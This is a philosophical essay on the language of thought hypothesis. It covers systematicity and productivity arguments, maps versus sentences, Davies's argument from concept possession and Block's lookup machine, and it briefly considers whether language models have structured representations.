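# Evidence for compositional, sentence-like representations in thinkers and neural networks

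## What would it mean to think in inner sentences?

The language of thought hypothesis is the claim that thinking takes place in an inner system of representations that resembles a language. Its words combine into sentences, and what a sentence means depends on what its words mean and how they combine. Philosophers often call this inner language Mentalese. On this hypothesis, someone who believes that whales are mammals has an inner sentence with that meaning, containing a word for whales and a word for mammals. If she also believes that Moby Dick is a whale, the two sentences can lead to a third, that Moby Dick is a mammal. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, which describes thinking, on this view, as a causal sequence of such sentences.

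William of Ockham worked out the idea of thinking in inner sentences in detail around 1323, but it received little attention for several centuries after the Middle Ages. Wilfrid Sellars revived it in the 1950s, when he proposed thinking of thoughts as a kind of inner speech that explains outer speech. In 1960 he imagined a robot that prints "sentences" about nearby objects on a tape and then calculates other sentences from them. Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) credits Gilbert Harman with first using the phrase "language of thought" in the present sense, in the late 1960s. Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) made the hypothesis famous. Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of perception, decision and speech understanding of his day already assumed that the mind computes over sentence-like representations, and that this was a good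 reason to believe such representations exist.

The inner language need not be English or any other language that people speak. Fodor thought it could not be a spoken language, because he held that children learn their first one by forming and testing guesses (say, that "cat" applies to cats), and they need a language to form the guesses in. On his view, an infant or an ape might think in inner sentences without knowing a word of any public language. Followers of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky think instead that people first learn a public language, then internalize it and think with it. The English-speaking voice that many people notice in their heads fits the Vygotskian view. It is not evidence for Fodor's, because people don't hear Mentalese, his proposed inner language. The usual answer to the worry that the brain would need a little interpreter to read Mentalese is that a thinker thinks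 in it and does not have to read it or think about it.

### Vehicle, content and constituent

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a representation's vehicle and its content. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content is what that state represents. The two can have quite different properties, as when the word "red" is printed in black.

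A representation and its content can also differ in structure. Suppose a dashboard light means that the oil is low. Its content has parts, since it concerns the oil and attributes lowness to it. But the light is simply on or off, and no part of it means "oil" or "low." Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum point out in *The Best Game in Town* that even a very simple neural network can represent that John smokes with a single node that has no inner structure. So we can't infer from a thought's complex content that the mental state itself is complex, and Fodor was explicit that his hypothesis concerned the complexity of the mental states themselves.

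A representation is complex if it has meaningful parts and atomic if it does not. A constituent is a part of a complex representation that has its own meaning and can recur in other representations. In "John ran and Mary jumped", "John ran" is a constituent, but "ran and Mary" is not, because it has no meaning as a unit. Syntax is the set of rules for combining constituents. These rules allow "Ann loves Bob" but not "loves the Bob Ann", and they explain how "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" can differ in meaning despite containing the same words. A system is compositional when the meanings of a representation's parts, together with their arrangement, determine the meaning of the whole.

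Comparing phrases with pictures helps to show what is special about constituents. If you delete "red" from "a red dog", "a dog" remains. But you can't scrape the red off a painting of a red dog without removing the dog too, because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, the same part of the picture shows both the colour and the dog's shape. The painting does have parts, such as a left half that may show the dog's head, but no part represents only the colour.

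Maps are harder to classify. A cartographer can delete the church symbol from a town map without changing the rest, and can use the same symbol on other maps. What the map represents depends on its symbols and their arrangement, so it seems to have both reusable parts and compositional meaning. But moving the church symbol changes its spatial relation to every other element, and the map has no equivalent of a subject position, which the church symbol could fill in one case and the school symbol in another. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, describes this as a holistic arrangement without hierarchy, and contrasts it with the recursive structure of propositions, in which one complex can sit inside another. Maps are also poorly suited to expressing logical relations. The negation of a map is not a map, and it is hard to see how one would draw "if the tenor is ill, then either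 the conductor will sing or the concert is off".

Some philosophers reply that maps do contain predicates. Either way, compositional meaning alone does not make a system sentence-like, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for a cluster of six marks. A mind may also use more than one format. Fodor allowed for mental images alongside inner sentences.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People who argue about the language of thought are often arguing about different claims. It helps to separate four of them, each of which adds something to the one before it.

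1. *Structured contents.* What people think has parts. The thought that Ann loves Bob concerns Ann, Bob and loving.
2. *Structured vehicles.* The inner states that carry those contents have recoverable parts as well, and the part that stands for Ann recurs in other thoughts about her.
3. *Structure-driven processing.* These parts, and their arrangement, make a difference to what the thinker thinks or does next.
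4. *Digital symbols.* The parts are digital symbols, and the mind handles them roughly as a computer handles its data.

Almost everyone accepts that the contents of thoughts are structured. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell both held that propositions have parts, and one can agree with them without taking a view on what happens in people's minds when they think.

Theorists disagree about what it means for the constituents of a structured vehicle to be "recoverable". For Fodor, whenever a complex representation occurs, its constituents must literally occur too, just as writing "Ann loves Bob" requires writing "Ann". Other theorists require only that some computation could extract the constituents from the whole, even if nothing in the whole looks like them.

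A representation can also have parts that don't affect how it is processed, so the claim that processing depends on structure is a further one. A parcel might carry both a written address and a barcode. The address has constituents (a name, a street, a town), but if the depot sorts by barcode alone, they have no effect on where the parcel goes. The standard example of processing that does depend on structure is the step from "P and Q" to "P". If a single mechanism detaches the first half of any such sentence, whatever P and Q are, then the inference depends on the sentence's structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* accordingly lists the claim that mental processes operate on syntax as a separate hypothesis, one that usually accompanies the language of thought.

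The claim about digital symbols is much stronger than it may sound. Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types. The system must be able to tell these types apart reliably, and digits must be able to form strings with a clear first, next and last member. A system can sort things into categories without using digits. For example, people see a continuous range of light as a handful of colours, but this does not show that their brains string digits together. Language does not need digits either, since people can write it in flowing handwriting without clearly separate letters.

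Piccinini's own definitions map onto these claims fairly well, though not perfectly:

- Representational LOT ("LOT" abbreviates "language of thought"): some cognitive states represent their targets in a language-like way. At a minimum this takes constituents that play the roles of subject and predicate, combine into simple sentences, and through these form complex ones. This is the claim of structured vehicles with an extra demand on the kind of structure. It includes no account of how the mind processes the sentences.
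- Computational LOT: Representational LOT, plus the claim that the mind processes these representations by computation. This belongs with structure-driven processing. The processing has to respect the meanings of the constituents, but its most basic operations may act on something smaller than an inner word.
- Classical LOT: Computational LOT, plus the claim that the representations and computations are digital. This is the claim about digital symbols, and it is Fodor's version.
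- Nonclassical LOT: Computational LOT, plus the claim that the representations and computations are not digital. It accepts structure-driven processing and denies digital symbols, so it is a rival to Classical LOT and not a weaker form of it. Piccinini defends it on the strength of evidence from neuroscience.

Other authors divide these hypotheses differently. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers uses only two labels. On his representational version, which is close to Piccinini's, people combine a representation of Biden with a representation of being president into *Biden is president*, and can reuse both. His computational version requires that inner words also be the smallest items on which the mind's computations operate, a requirement that Piccinini deliberately leaves out of his Computational LOT. Chalmers accepts the representational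 hypothesis and rejects the computational one, so someone who read "computational" in Piccinini's sense would misjudge what Chalmers is rejecting.

How past authors are classified also depends on how one defines the positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Harman among those who accepted a mental language without classical computation. Piccinini counts him as Classical and quotes passages from 1973 in which Harman treats a person as an automaton with a program. Those passages seem to favour Piccinini's reading.

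### Neural networks, and the trouble with a list of numbers

An artificial neural network is a system that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. An activation vector is a list of the activations of a group of units at one moment.

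A language model is a network that learns to predict text by computing how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Most language models today are transformers, which Millière and Buckner (2026) explain for philosophers in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A transformer first assigns a vector to each token. At every layer, a mechanism called attention then updates these vectors by computing how relevant other tokens are to a given token and mixing in information from them accordingly. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". By the later layers, what began as a generic vector for one token carries a good deal of information about the surrounding passage.

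Where in such a vector would one look for constituents? On a common view, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out as the Linear Representation Hypothesis, a network's inner state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that it encodes:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for *cats* is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for *sleep* is (1, −1, 3). Their sum is (3, 0, 3). No entry in the sum means cats. The first entry, for example, combines 2 from *cats* with 1 from *sleep*. You can't recover the original vectors from the sum alone, because infinitely many other pairs, such as (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2), add up to (3, 0, 3). Addition also ignores order, so "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" have the same sum.

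The list's parts are its entries, but Chalmers notes that the individual units in a word's vector often have no clear meaning. The letters of a printed word have no meaning either, but the letters c-a-t have their own stretch of the page. In the sum, the same three entries are used for both *cats* and *sleep*, as with the painting of the red dog, so *cats* is not present by Fodor's literal standard.

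The sum may meet the weaker standard. Suppose that the network's only concepts are *cats*, *sleep* and *dogs*, with *dogs* at (0, 2, 1). Then only *cats* plus *sleep* adds up to (3, 0, 3), so anyone who knows the network's concepts can recover the parts from the sum. Whether the network itself uses those parts would still be an open question. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for each token, so "Biden is president" can appear as a row of distinct vectors, but it is then unclear what each vector contains after attention has mixed information between them. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have structured representations. Chalmers thinks it arguable that they do. Klein, whose argument *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) cites, holds that they represent structure but probably do not use structured representations, which would make them something like a vastly more capable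 dashboard light.

### Reflection or experiment

Knowledge is a priori when its justification does not depend on experience, as with the knowledge that 7 is prime. Armchair knowledge is gained by reflection, without any observation or experiment on the matter in question, though it may draw on earlier experience.

Older defences of mental language mostly relied on introspection or armchair reflection, and Piccinini dates the turn towards a scientific model of the mind to Sellars in 1956. Can reflection on what it is to think, or to have a concept, settle whether a thinker's inner states have parts that play a causal role? The dashboard light example suggests that it cannot, since knowing what the light means doesn't tell a driver how it is built. And if the question calls for evidence, how can we test for such parts when many different inner arrangements can produce the same outward behaviour?

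## Why infer inner sentences from what thinkers can do?

Nobody can yet detect Mentalese directly in a brain, so its defenders usually argue from what thinkers can do. They identify a pattern in people's abilities, show that inner sentences would explain it, and argue that rival explanations do worse. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when she diagnoses measles from a child's rash and fever. The symptoms don't logically guarantee that the child has measles, but measles explains them better than anything else does.

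### Productivity

One argument, which goes back to Fodor's 1975 book, starts from the number of thoughts people can have. Someone who can think about Annette's father can also think about his father, and about that man's father. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think the negation of that thought, and the negation of that negation. Neither series has an obvious last member, yet a finite brain can't hold a ready-made state for each thought. The proposed explanation is that a thinker has a finite stock of concepts and some rules for combining them. One name and one rule cover the whole series about Annette's ancestors: put "the father of" before a term, and the result refers to the father of whoever the term refers to.

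In *Mental Maps*, Blumson points out that reusable parts are not enough to form indefinitely many sentences without a recursive rule, one that can apply to its own results. If a language had only names and simple predicates like "sleeps", a thinker who knew five names and four predicates could form only twenty sentences.

One objection is that people have only a finite number of thoughts before they die, so a long enough list of separate states would match every thought that anyone ever has. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn answer that the limits on thought seem to come from memory and attention, because people often understand more when they have extra time, stronger motivation, or a pencil and paper. Nobody will live long enough to add two numbers with a trillion digits each, but we don't conclude that people's knowledge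 of addition stops at some particular number.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who modelled the mind with neural networks, were not persuaded. They pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is short and grammatical but which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand a much longer recursive sentence, a nursery rhyme that runs from a dog that chased a cat to the house that Jack built, so recursion itself can't be the obstacle. This reply shows only that people can handle some recursive sentences. The claim that their ability has no limit in principle remains an idealization. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that an opponent could reject it, so they rested their case on a weaker premise.

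### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that abilities to think come in groups. You don't find people who can think that John loves the girl but can't think that the girl loves John. They contrast this with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic in the same way. They thought it would be strange if you could train an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never train it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They offered this as a bet and cited no experiment.

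To see why inner words would explain the pattern, take an imaginary thinker with exactly four thoughts:

- John loves John.
- John loves Mary.
- Mary loves John.
- Mary loves Mary.

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, describes two ways to build such a thinker. One mind has four unrelated symbols, written as the four card suits. A heart means that John loves Mary, a club means that Mary loves John, and neither has meaningful parts. The other mind has a word for John, a word for Mary, a word for loving and a rule that combines them. Both minds can think all four thoughts, so we couldn't tell them apart by listing their present thoughts. But they should learn and forget differently, provided that the rule lets either name fill either place.

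| Change | Mind with four card suits | Mind with two names and a relation |
|---|---|---|
| It acquires a way to think about Bob | It needs five new symbols to think all the new thoughts about who loves whom, and it could acquire just one of them | One new name brings all five new thoughts |
| It acquires a way to think about liking | It needs four new symbols, each of which it could acquire alone | One new word brings all four new thoughts |
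| It loses one symbol or word | It loses one thought, which could be any of the four | It loses three thoughts if the word is a name, and all four if the word is "loves" |

Each card suit can be present or absent independently of the others, so the card-suit mind could end up with any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of thoughts. The mind with words has only four possibilities. It can think all four thoughts, only that John loves John, only that Mary loves Mary, or none of them. It could never think that John loves Mary while being unable to think that Mary loves John, a gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say we don't find in people.

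A defender of the card-suit mind could add a mechanism ensuring that anyone who can think the heart can also think the club, and vice versa. But the same kind of mechanism could tie the heart to a symbol for *cats sleep*. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made this complaint about neural networks in 1990. A designer can wire a network so that it can represent one thing's relation to another exactly when it can represent the reverse, but she can as easily wire it to pair the first relation with something irrelevant. The added mechanism is ad hoc, meaning that it is justified only by making the theory fit the facts. A theory with inner words doesn't need it. On that theory, the ability to think one thought brings the ability to think the other because the two share words, which is also why they concern the same people and the same relation. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network must either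 leave systematicity unexplained or be a way of building inner sentences.

### Coherence of inference

The same reasoning applies to the step from "P and Q" to "P". It would be bizarre if someone could infer that John went to the store from the premise that John and Mary went, and from the premise that John, Mary, Susan and Sally went, but not from the premise that John, Mary and Susan went. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain why there are no such people by supposing that all three premises have the same inner form, and that a single operation detaches the part about John. They allow exceptions when a premise is too long or complicated for someone to manage.

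Suppose that each premise is a single node in a network, with no parts. A designer can connect the nodes for two people and four people to the conclusion but leave the node for three people unconnected. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a mind of this sort that simplifies only the premises it acquired on a Tuesday, which unstructured nodes do not rule out.

Inner words must also keep their meanings from one thought to another. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. Paul Smolensky, who worked on neural networks, had suggested that a representation's meaning shifts somewhat with context, so that its meanings in different contexts share only a family resemblance. But if "slower than" stood for slightly different relations in the two premises, it is hard to see why the conclusion should follow. Both relations could be transitive, meaning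 that they carry over from one pair to the next in this way, and the conclusion still might not follow. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

### Is the evidence good enough?

Fodor and Pylyshyn cite few experiments for these claims, as Anthony Chemero has complained. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, replies that their evidence comes from a parallel with language, where examples are as plentiful as sentences. Aizawa traces this evidence to a fact that Noam Chomsky made central to linguistics in the 1960s: most sentences people hear are new to them, and they understand them at once. They must therefore be able to extend what they learned from a limited sample of sentences to a much larger set. This is good evidence that people's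 grasp of language is systematic, but it is less direct evidence about thought.

Robert Cummins argued that the inference to structured thoughts assumes what it should prove. "Mary loves John" is a rearrangement of "John loves Mary", but these are sentences. If we call one thought a rearrangement of the other, we seem to have already decided that thoughts have parts. Davis (2005), in *On begging the systematicity question*, denies that the evidence presupposes any such structure. Aizawa, for example, states it as a dependence between two abilities, where a person wouldn't be able to think that John loves Mary if she weren't able to think that Mary loves John. This leaves open what her inner states are like, and we could ask whether the same dependence holds for the card-suit mind. Davis accepts that a network without structured thoughts might therefore explain the dependence too, though he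 expects its explanation to be ad hoc.

It is harder to say exactly which thoughts should go together. Nobody expects a person who can think that John loves Mary to be able to think "loves John Mary", so a definition of systematicity has to mention kinds of words or concepts. In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson (2004) considers the natural definition, that a language is systematic if replacing any expression in a sentence with another of the same kind always leaves a sentence. English often fails this test. "Stow" and "put" are both transitive verbs, but you can say "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Similarly, you can say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book".

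We could divide words into finer kinds until any two words of the same kind behaved alike. The definition would then hold, but only because we had chosen the kinds to make it hold. Johnson also argues that linguists have no use for such kinds. "Cook" behaves like "boil" in one respect ("the meat boiled", "the meat cooked") and like "eat" in another ("Mary ate", "Mary cooked"). Two overlapping kinds of verb explain both similarities, while three separate kinds would make them look like coincidences. If we may sort words however we like, even a learner who accepts "Sue shot John" and rejects "Sue loves John" has a systematic language, because we can put "shot" and "loves" in different kinds.

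Johnson thinks the problem is worse for thought, because nobody has an independent list of the kinds of concepts. Cummins had claimed that anyone who can imagine two objects in a scene can imagine them with their places swapped. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doesn't think he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box.

Aizawa replies that the argument doesn't need a general law, because thought is systematic to some extent and the task is to explain why it is as systematic as it is. Fodor remarked that even a little systematicity was a problem for his opponents, whose theories were compatible with thought having none. I think this answers the demand for a definition, since people had good reason to seek an explanation of the tides before anyone could predict them exactly. But it doesn't remove Johnson's doubt about the evidence. A language of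 thought might have gaps, as natural languages do. Many philosophers found it obvious that language was systematic in a sense that "put" and "stow" show to be false, so their confidence about thought should not count for much.

Salje (2018), in *Talking our way to systematicity*, examines whether the systematicity of language is evidence that thought is language-like. She adopts from Camp a stricter standard than systematicity alone. A timeline is systematic, since you can rearrange the events on it, but it can only show things that have a place in time. The rules for combining words, by contrast, put hardly any limit on what the words can be about, and Salje calls this unconstrained systematicity. To show that thinking is language-like, one would have to show that thoughts combine this freely. She considers three reasons for believing that if sentences combine this freely, thoughts do too.

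We could argue in two ways that thought is systematic because language is, but both arguments have problems. The first is that sentences express thoughts, so thought must have at least the range of language. But sentences and thoughts don't match one to one. "I'm hungry" expresses a different thought for each speaker, while "Mary kicked the dog" and "The dog was kicked by Mary" express the same one. We therefore can't simply derive the rules for combining thoughts from the rules for combining words. The second argument is that thought resembles language in other ways, so we could infer that it is also systematic in the same way. But the best-known account of that resemblance is the language of thought hypothesis, and the main argument for that hypothesis starts from the systematicity of thought, so the reasoning is circular.

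The remaining suggestion is that nobody could learn a language unless their thoughts already combined the way its words do. Salje objects that people also learn to express their thoughts in maps, so by the same reasoning their thoughts would have to combine the way map symbols do. She finds the idea that people think in several formats quite attractive, but it isn't what defenders of inner sentences had in mind.

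Aizawa makes a relevant argument against Antoni Gomila, David Travieso and Lorena Lobo, who hold that thought gets its systematicity from language. Each new word multiplies the number of sentences that a speaker can understand. If her thoughts had no parts to combine, there would be no reason to expect the range of thoughts she can have to grow at the same rate. She might work out the grammar of "Mary loves John" without being able to have the corresponding thought. This suggests that something in a speaker's thinking is combinatorial, but it doesn't show that the format is sentence-like throughout, and it doesn't apply to infants or animals without language.

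### Do inner sentences give the best explanation?

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson have proposed that beliefs might work like maps. Anyone who can understand a map that puts Collingwood east of Fitzroy (two suburbs of Melbourne) can understand one that puts Fitzroy east of Collingwood, and people can understand an unlimited number of new maps. If maps are both systematic and productive, sentences seem to have no advantage over them in explaining what thinkers can do.

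Blumson agrees about the maps but denies that they offer a rival explanation. He thinks they are systematic because the same parts can recur in different maps, and productive at least partly because the rules for reading them are recursive. For example, if you know the height of one contour line, and that the next is a fixed interval higher or lower, you can work out the height of any number of lines. He contrasts maps with the French flag, whose three colours stand for liberty, equality and fraternity. The colours don't have those meanings in other flags, so understanding the French flag doesn't help anyone understand another.

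This saves the inference but weakens its conclusion. If maps explain the facts as well as sentences do, the facts support reusable parts and rules of combination, but not subjects and predicates in particular. Camp accepts the compositional structure but, for this reason, declines to call it a language. Some philosophers argue for sentences over maps by appealing to logical relations that maps seem to lack, but Blumson thinks maps have logical structure too.

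Inner words also don't guarantee systematicity. Imagine a mind whose rule allows "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. Its inner sentences have meaningful parts, yet it can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Likewise, a mind with structured premises might have a rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" but no rule for inferring it from "P and Q and R". To exclude these cases, the theorist must also assume that the rules are general. In *The Systematicity of Inference* (2003), Aizawa concludes that defenders of inner sentences and defenders of networks both rely on arbitrary assumptions, which weaken their explanations.

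Aizawa takes his standard for explanation from the history of science. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, could match this only by setting the two planets' circles to keep pace with the sun. In Copernicus's system, it follows from the planets orbiting the sun inside the Earth's path. Inner sentences were supposed to explain systematicity without such an adjustment, but Aizawa argues that they need one too. Robert Hadley had argued in 1997 that the inner-sentence and neural-network theories both explain systematicity, because it follows from each with suitable additions. Aizawa answers that this makes explanation too easy, since Ptolemy's theory would also count as explaining the planets' positions.

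Martínez-Manrique holds that even if systematicity doesn't strictly follow from inner sentences, they still explain it much more robustly than the alternatives. He is supported by the number of assumptions each explanation needs. With inner sentences, the single assumption that any name can fill either place in a relation covers every name and relation the thinker ever acquires. The card-suit mind needs a separate link for each pair of thoughts, which means 45 links for ten people and one relation, and 45 more for every new relation. So inner sentences explain systematicity better than unstructured states do, though the difference is one of degree.

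Explaining the evidence somewhat better than its rivals can make a hypothesis probable, but a better explanation may always turn up. Blumson notes that Martin Davies (1992), William Lycan (1993) and Georges Rey (1995) gave deductive versions of the argument, on which structured inner states follow from the systematicity of thought. If systematicity is in turn part of what it is to think, as Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint implies, then it follows that every thinker has structured inner states, and no rival explanation could overturn the conclusion. Johnson objects that if nothing counts as a thought unless it recombines with others, we have to ask whether human beings have thoughts.

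## Does having concepts require reasoning with a common inner cause?

Martin Davies's version of the deductive argument starts from what it takes to have a concept:

1. Thinkers have concepts.
2. Having a concept involves being disposed to draw certain inferences because of their form.
3. Inferences that someone draws because of their form are causally systematic, which means that one common mechanism produces all the inferences of that form.
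4. A process can be causally systematic only if its inputs have syntactic properties, which go with the inputs' meanings and also determine what the inputs cause.
5. So thinkers have a language of thought.

Davies first gave the argument in a 1989 talk at a cognitive science colloquium in Donostia (San Sebastián), and published it in 1992 as "Aunty's own argument for the language of thought". In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he used it to show a tension between our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers and connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. He returned to the argument in *Language, thought, and the language of thought (aunty's own argument revisited)* (1998) and again in 2004.

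Fodor's character "Aunty" is a conservative relative who would rather accept connectionism than believe in inner sentences. Davies (2004), in *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge*, imagines her as having some sympathy for the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who distrusted explanations of thinking in terms of hidden processes. But she is fundamentally a neo-Fregean: she follows Frege in holding that thoughts consist of concepts, or ways of thinking about things. Davies claims that this view gives her a "relatively non-empirical" argument for the hypothesis that there are inner sentences.

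The argument relies on a bold claim when it moves from what someone's concepts are to what causes her inferences. The later step from a common mechanism to syntax has its own difficulties, and in *Externalism, architecturalism, and epistemic warrant* (1998) Davies also worried about whether reflection could give anyone such knowledge of the mind.

### What it takes to have a concept

Under Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint (*The Varieties of Reference*, 1982), anyone who can think that *a* is F and has the concept of being G can also think that *a* is G. In Grzankowski's example (*Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, 2022), someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. The constraint concerns what people can think in good conditions, so a person who can't think a particular thought because of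 a blow to the head or a painful memory is not a counterexample.

This sounds like the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but they treated it as an observed pattern to be explained, while Evans treated it as a condition on being a thought at all. He contrasted thoughts with how the brain locates a sound. To do this, the brain has to represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but it needn't be able to represent the speed of light or the distance between anything else. Davies imagines a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk. By Evans's standard, the creature's detector carries information about hawks and beetles but doesn't show that the creature has either concept.

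Human vision has similar gaps. Grzankowski describes looking at a chart of coloured squares. He can see that two neighbouring squares match, but a third is too far away for him to get a good look at it together with either of them. He can see the colour of all three, but he can't see whether the third matches the other two, so he has to look back and forth and rely on memory.

Philosophers disagree about how freely concepts have to recombine. Christopher Peacocke limits each concept to a range of things that it can sensibly apply to, so there would be no thought that the number seven is tall. Grzankowski suspects that only a prior theory would lead anyone to deny that this is a thought, and Camp has also argued that such odd combinations are real thoughts. But Camp requires a thinker to manage fewer combinations than Evans does. In a 2009 paper, she required only that a thinker be able to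 have many of the thoughts that the thinker's concepts could form, and have them when the things they are about are absent. Imogen Dickie, in *The generality of particular thought*, likewise objects to two arguments for Evans's strong constraint and defends a weaker one.

Davies's argument can work with a weak constraint. Suppose that someone can apply *bachelor* only to the forty men in her village. She still draws forty inferences about who is unmarried, and we can still ask whether they have a common cause. A weak constraint would be a problem only if it counted someone as having concepts when she could apply each of them to only one thing, because then there would be no second inference to share a cause with the first.

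The Generality Constraint concerns which thoughts a person can have, but the argument also needs a claim about which inferences she draws. Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) provides one. On his account, to have the concept *and*, she must find it compelling to infer "P" from "P and Q", and to infer "P and Q" from "P" together with "Q". She must find these inferences compelling without needing a further reason, and because they have those forms. The last condition excludes someone who has memorized a long list of acceptable inferences without noticing what they have in common. He argues similarly that anyone who has a concept such as *bachelor* or *tall* knows what it is for an arbitrary object to fall under it, so her knowledge can't consist of a list of separate facts about particular objects.

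Fodor would reject the premise that having a concept involves being disposed to draw certain inferences, even though it leads to his own conclusion. In his later work he held that you have the concept *bachelor* if your thoughts can be about bachelors, and that you need not draw any particular inference. The premise seems more plausible for some concepts than for others. It is hard to imagine someone who understands "and" but sees no reason to accept "P" on being told "P and Q". It is easier to imagine someone who has picked up the word "bachelor" from conversation and wrongly believes that a few bachelors are married, but whose thoughts are still about bachelors.

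### One mechanism or many?

Davies's example of an inference has the pattern "*a* is F, so *a* is H". Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, fills it in: someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and likewise for Elmer. These inferences have the same form in the relevant sense because only the name changes. This notion of form is narrower than the logician's, because "bachelor" and "unmarried" stay fixed, whereas in logic "P and Q, so P" is a form whatever sentences "P" and "Q" stand for.

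Suppose two women, Nina and Ruth, each know three bachelors, Oscar, Elmer and Hugo, and conclude that all three are unmarried. Nina has a single mechanism that takes her from the thought that someone is a bachelor to the thought that he is unmarried. Ruth has three separate mechanisms, one that takes her from Oscar's being a bachelor to his being unmarried, and one each for Elmer and Hugo. Both women draw the same conclusions from the same premises.

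Nina's inferences are causally systematic, but Ruth's are not. Davies calls a process causally systematic with respect to a pattern if there is a mechanism whose presence explains every transition that fits the pattern. He adds that "causal systematicity requires real commonality of process," so the mechanism must itself produce the output from the input in accordance with the pattern, not just be involved somewhere along the way. Suppose the same blood supply powers Ruth's three mechanisms. If it fails, all three inferences stop, so it is a common cause of a sort. But it doesn't explain why Ruth infers that a bachelor is unmarried rather than, say, tall.

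The definition is relative to a pattern, so the same mind can meet it for one pattern but not another. For example, Nina might have one mechanism for bachelors and another for spinsters. Her reasoning would then be causally systematic for "*a* is a bachelor, so *a* is unmarried", but not for the broader pattern that covers both bachelors and spinsters.

An observer could tell the two women apart by how they learn and forget, as with the card-suit mind and the mind with words. Damage to Nina's mechanism should disrupt all three inferences at once, while Ruth could lose the one about Hugo and keep the others. In 1981 Evans used this kind of evidence to separate two hypotheses about a speaker who understands a hundred sentences made from ten names and ten predicates. She might have a separate disposition for each sentence, or one for each name and each predicate. Davies developed his notion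 of causal systematicity from this work. But Evans treated patterns of learning and loss as evidence about how a particular speaker works, whereas step 3 is the claim that anyone who has the concept must work as Nina does.

Davies reaches this conclusion by treating the inferences about Oscar and Elmer as displays of one underlying capacity, mastery of the concept *bachelor*. He then says that we should explain what it is to have a common capacity "in terms of a common explanation, adverting to a common state". So if Ruth has no common state, she has no common capacity and therefore hasn't mastered the concept.

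### Is it enough to get the answers right?

One could defend Ruth by saying that she draws every inference a person with the concept should draw, and that nothing more could matter. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that makes this defense hard to accept.

In Block's thought experiment, a judge and a machine exchange typed messages for an hour. Typing speed is limited, so they could have only finitely many conversations. Programmers store in advance every possible conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Nobody could build such a machine, because the list would be far too long to store, but Block needed it only to be possible in principle. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that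 it would have no intelligence of its own, since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

If the judge says that Oscar is a bachelor and asks whether he is married, the machine prints "No". It gives the same reply about Elmer, but takes it from a different stored conversation. The same search procedure finds both replies, but it is as uninformative as Ruth's blood supply, because it would work equally well on a list of conversations in which every bachelor was said to be married.

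Block's machine is a strong reason to think that correct behaviour doesn't suffice for thought. But it lacks so much that we can't tell from it which missing feature matters. It never sees anyone, remembers nothing from one hour to the next and wants nothing. It also makes no inferences, so it doesn't have separate routes for inferring that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is. Ruth does make inferences, and she may also have been to weddings, have an opinion about Hugo's prospects, and use her beliefs to decide whom to invite to dinner. So we can deny that the machine thinks and still be unsure about her.

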